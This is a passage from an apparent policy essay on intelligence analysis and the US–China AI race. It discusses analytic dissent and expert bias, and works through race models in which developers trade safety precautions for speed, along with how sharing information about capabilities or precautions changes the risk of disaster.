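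Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts in 2019. Not everyone trained in it followed all the steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced the tendency to favor an existing belief, and signs that it could make judgments less consistent.

Dissent has a mixed record too. On Iraq's aluminum tubes, the Energy Department's centrifuge experts were right and the majority overruled them. Major General Keegan also dissented, but he was wrong about the suspected beam weapon at Semipalatinsk. Leaders therefore need to know why an office disagrees and whether it has been right before. Agencies could build a record of each office's accuracy by stating probabilities and dates instead of writing that something "might" happen.

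Technical experts could explain which unusual-looking behavior is normal in the industry. People who have worked at AI companies know how many chips it takes to serve customers and how often rivals overbuild for fear of falling behind. But these experts have their own interests, since a foreign threat can help their former employers win contracts or avoid regulation. Drawing experts from companies, universities and government would reduce that problem but not remove it.

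Analysts could also ask in every estimate whether the rival is reacting to their own side's actions, which American analysts almost never did during the Cold War. There is good reason to require the question, because an agency whose government has just tightened chip controls would find it awkward to raise.

### Can information make a race worse?

Most of these proposals assume that better information makes rivals safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) challenges that assumption. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how many precautions to take, knowing that every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score for skill minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that harms everyone.

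The table applies their equations to two teams that each consider losing to the other as bad as the disaster. A team gains one point by dropping every precaution. Skill ranges from 0 to 1 points in one column and from 0 to 2 in the other.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, skill 0 to 1 | Risk of disaster, skill 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 33% |
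| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

When both teams know exactly where they stand, the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be and still win. With a lead of 0.8 points, it can keep 80 percent of its precautions. With a lead of 0.1 points, it can keep only 10 percent. Teams that don't know where they stand can't match their precautions to their lead this precisely, and when skill matters enough, neither gains by dropping any.

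Developers test their own models and outsiders publish rankings, so total ignorance is unrealistic and the practical comparison is between the last two rows. Those rows are the same in the first column, but in the second, learning the rival's skill raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent.

The model also leaves out misreading, since none of its teams holds a false belief. Suppose a leader with a real lead of 0.8 wrongly thinks it is only 0.1 ahead. It drops 90 percent of its precautions, and the risk of disaster is 90 percent instead of the 20 percent it would have been with accurate information. The opposite error lowers the risk, because a leader that overestimates its lead takes so many precautions that a rival that knows the truth can overtake it while still being fairly careful. Accurate information is therefore most valuable when a government overestimates its rival's progress, as American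 officials did in the missile gap.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, models a race in which developers trade safety for performance, a disaster affects everyone, and a lead improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large advantage. Revealing capabilities can lower the danger or raise it, since a developer who learns that it is far ahead can relax, while two who learn that they are close have more reason to take risks.

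Under these race models, the case for publishing exact progress is weakest now, when Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones and some officials think the first superintelligence will decide everything. But the race models are about information on capability. Neither side learns how close the race is from news that an intrusion was an accident, or from a better method for testing an AI model's safety. The race models also leave out deals between rivals. If the United States and China could each verify that the other was taking precautions, neither would have to drop its own for fear of losing, so openness about precautions could help even in a close race.

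A state that is behind may also react badly when others find out. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. Some historians think the exposure helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the following year. Chinese officials may have similar worries about disclosing how many chips they have, since American export controls have limited their supply. They would have less to lose by first sharing accident reports and test methods.
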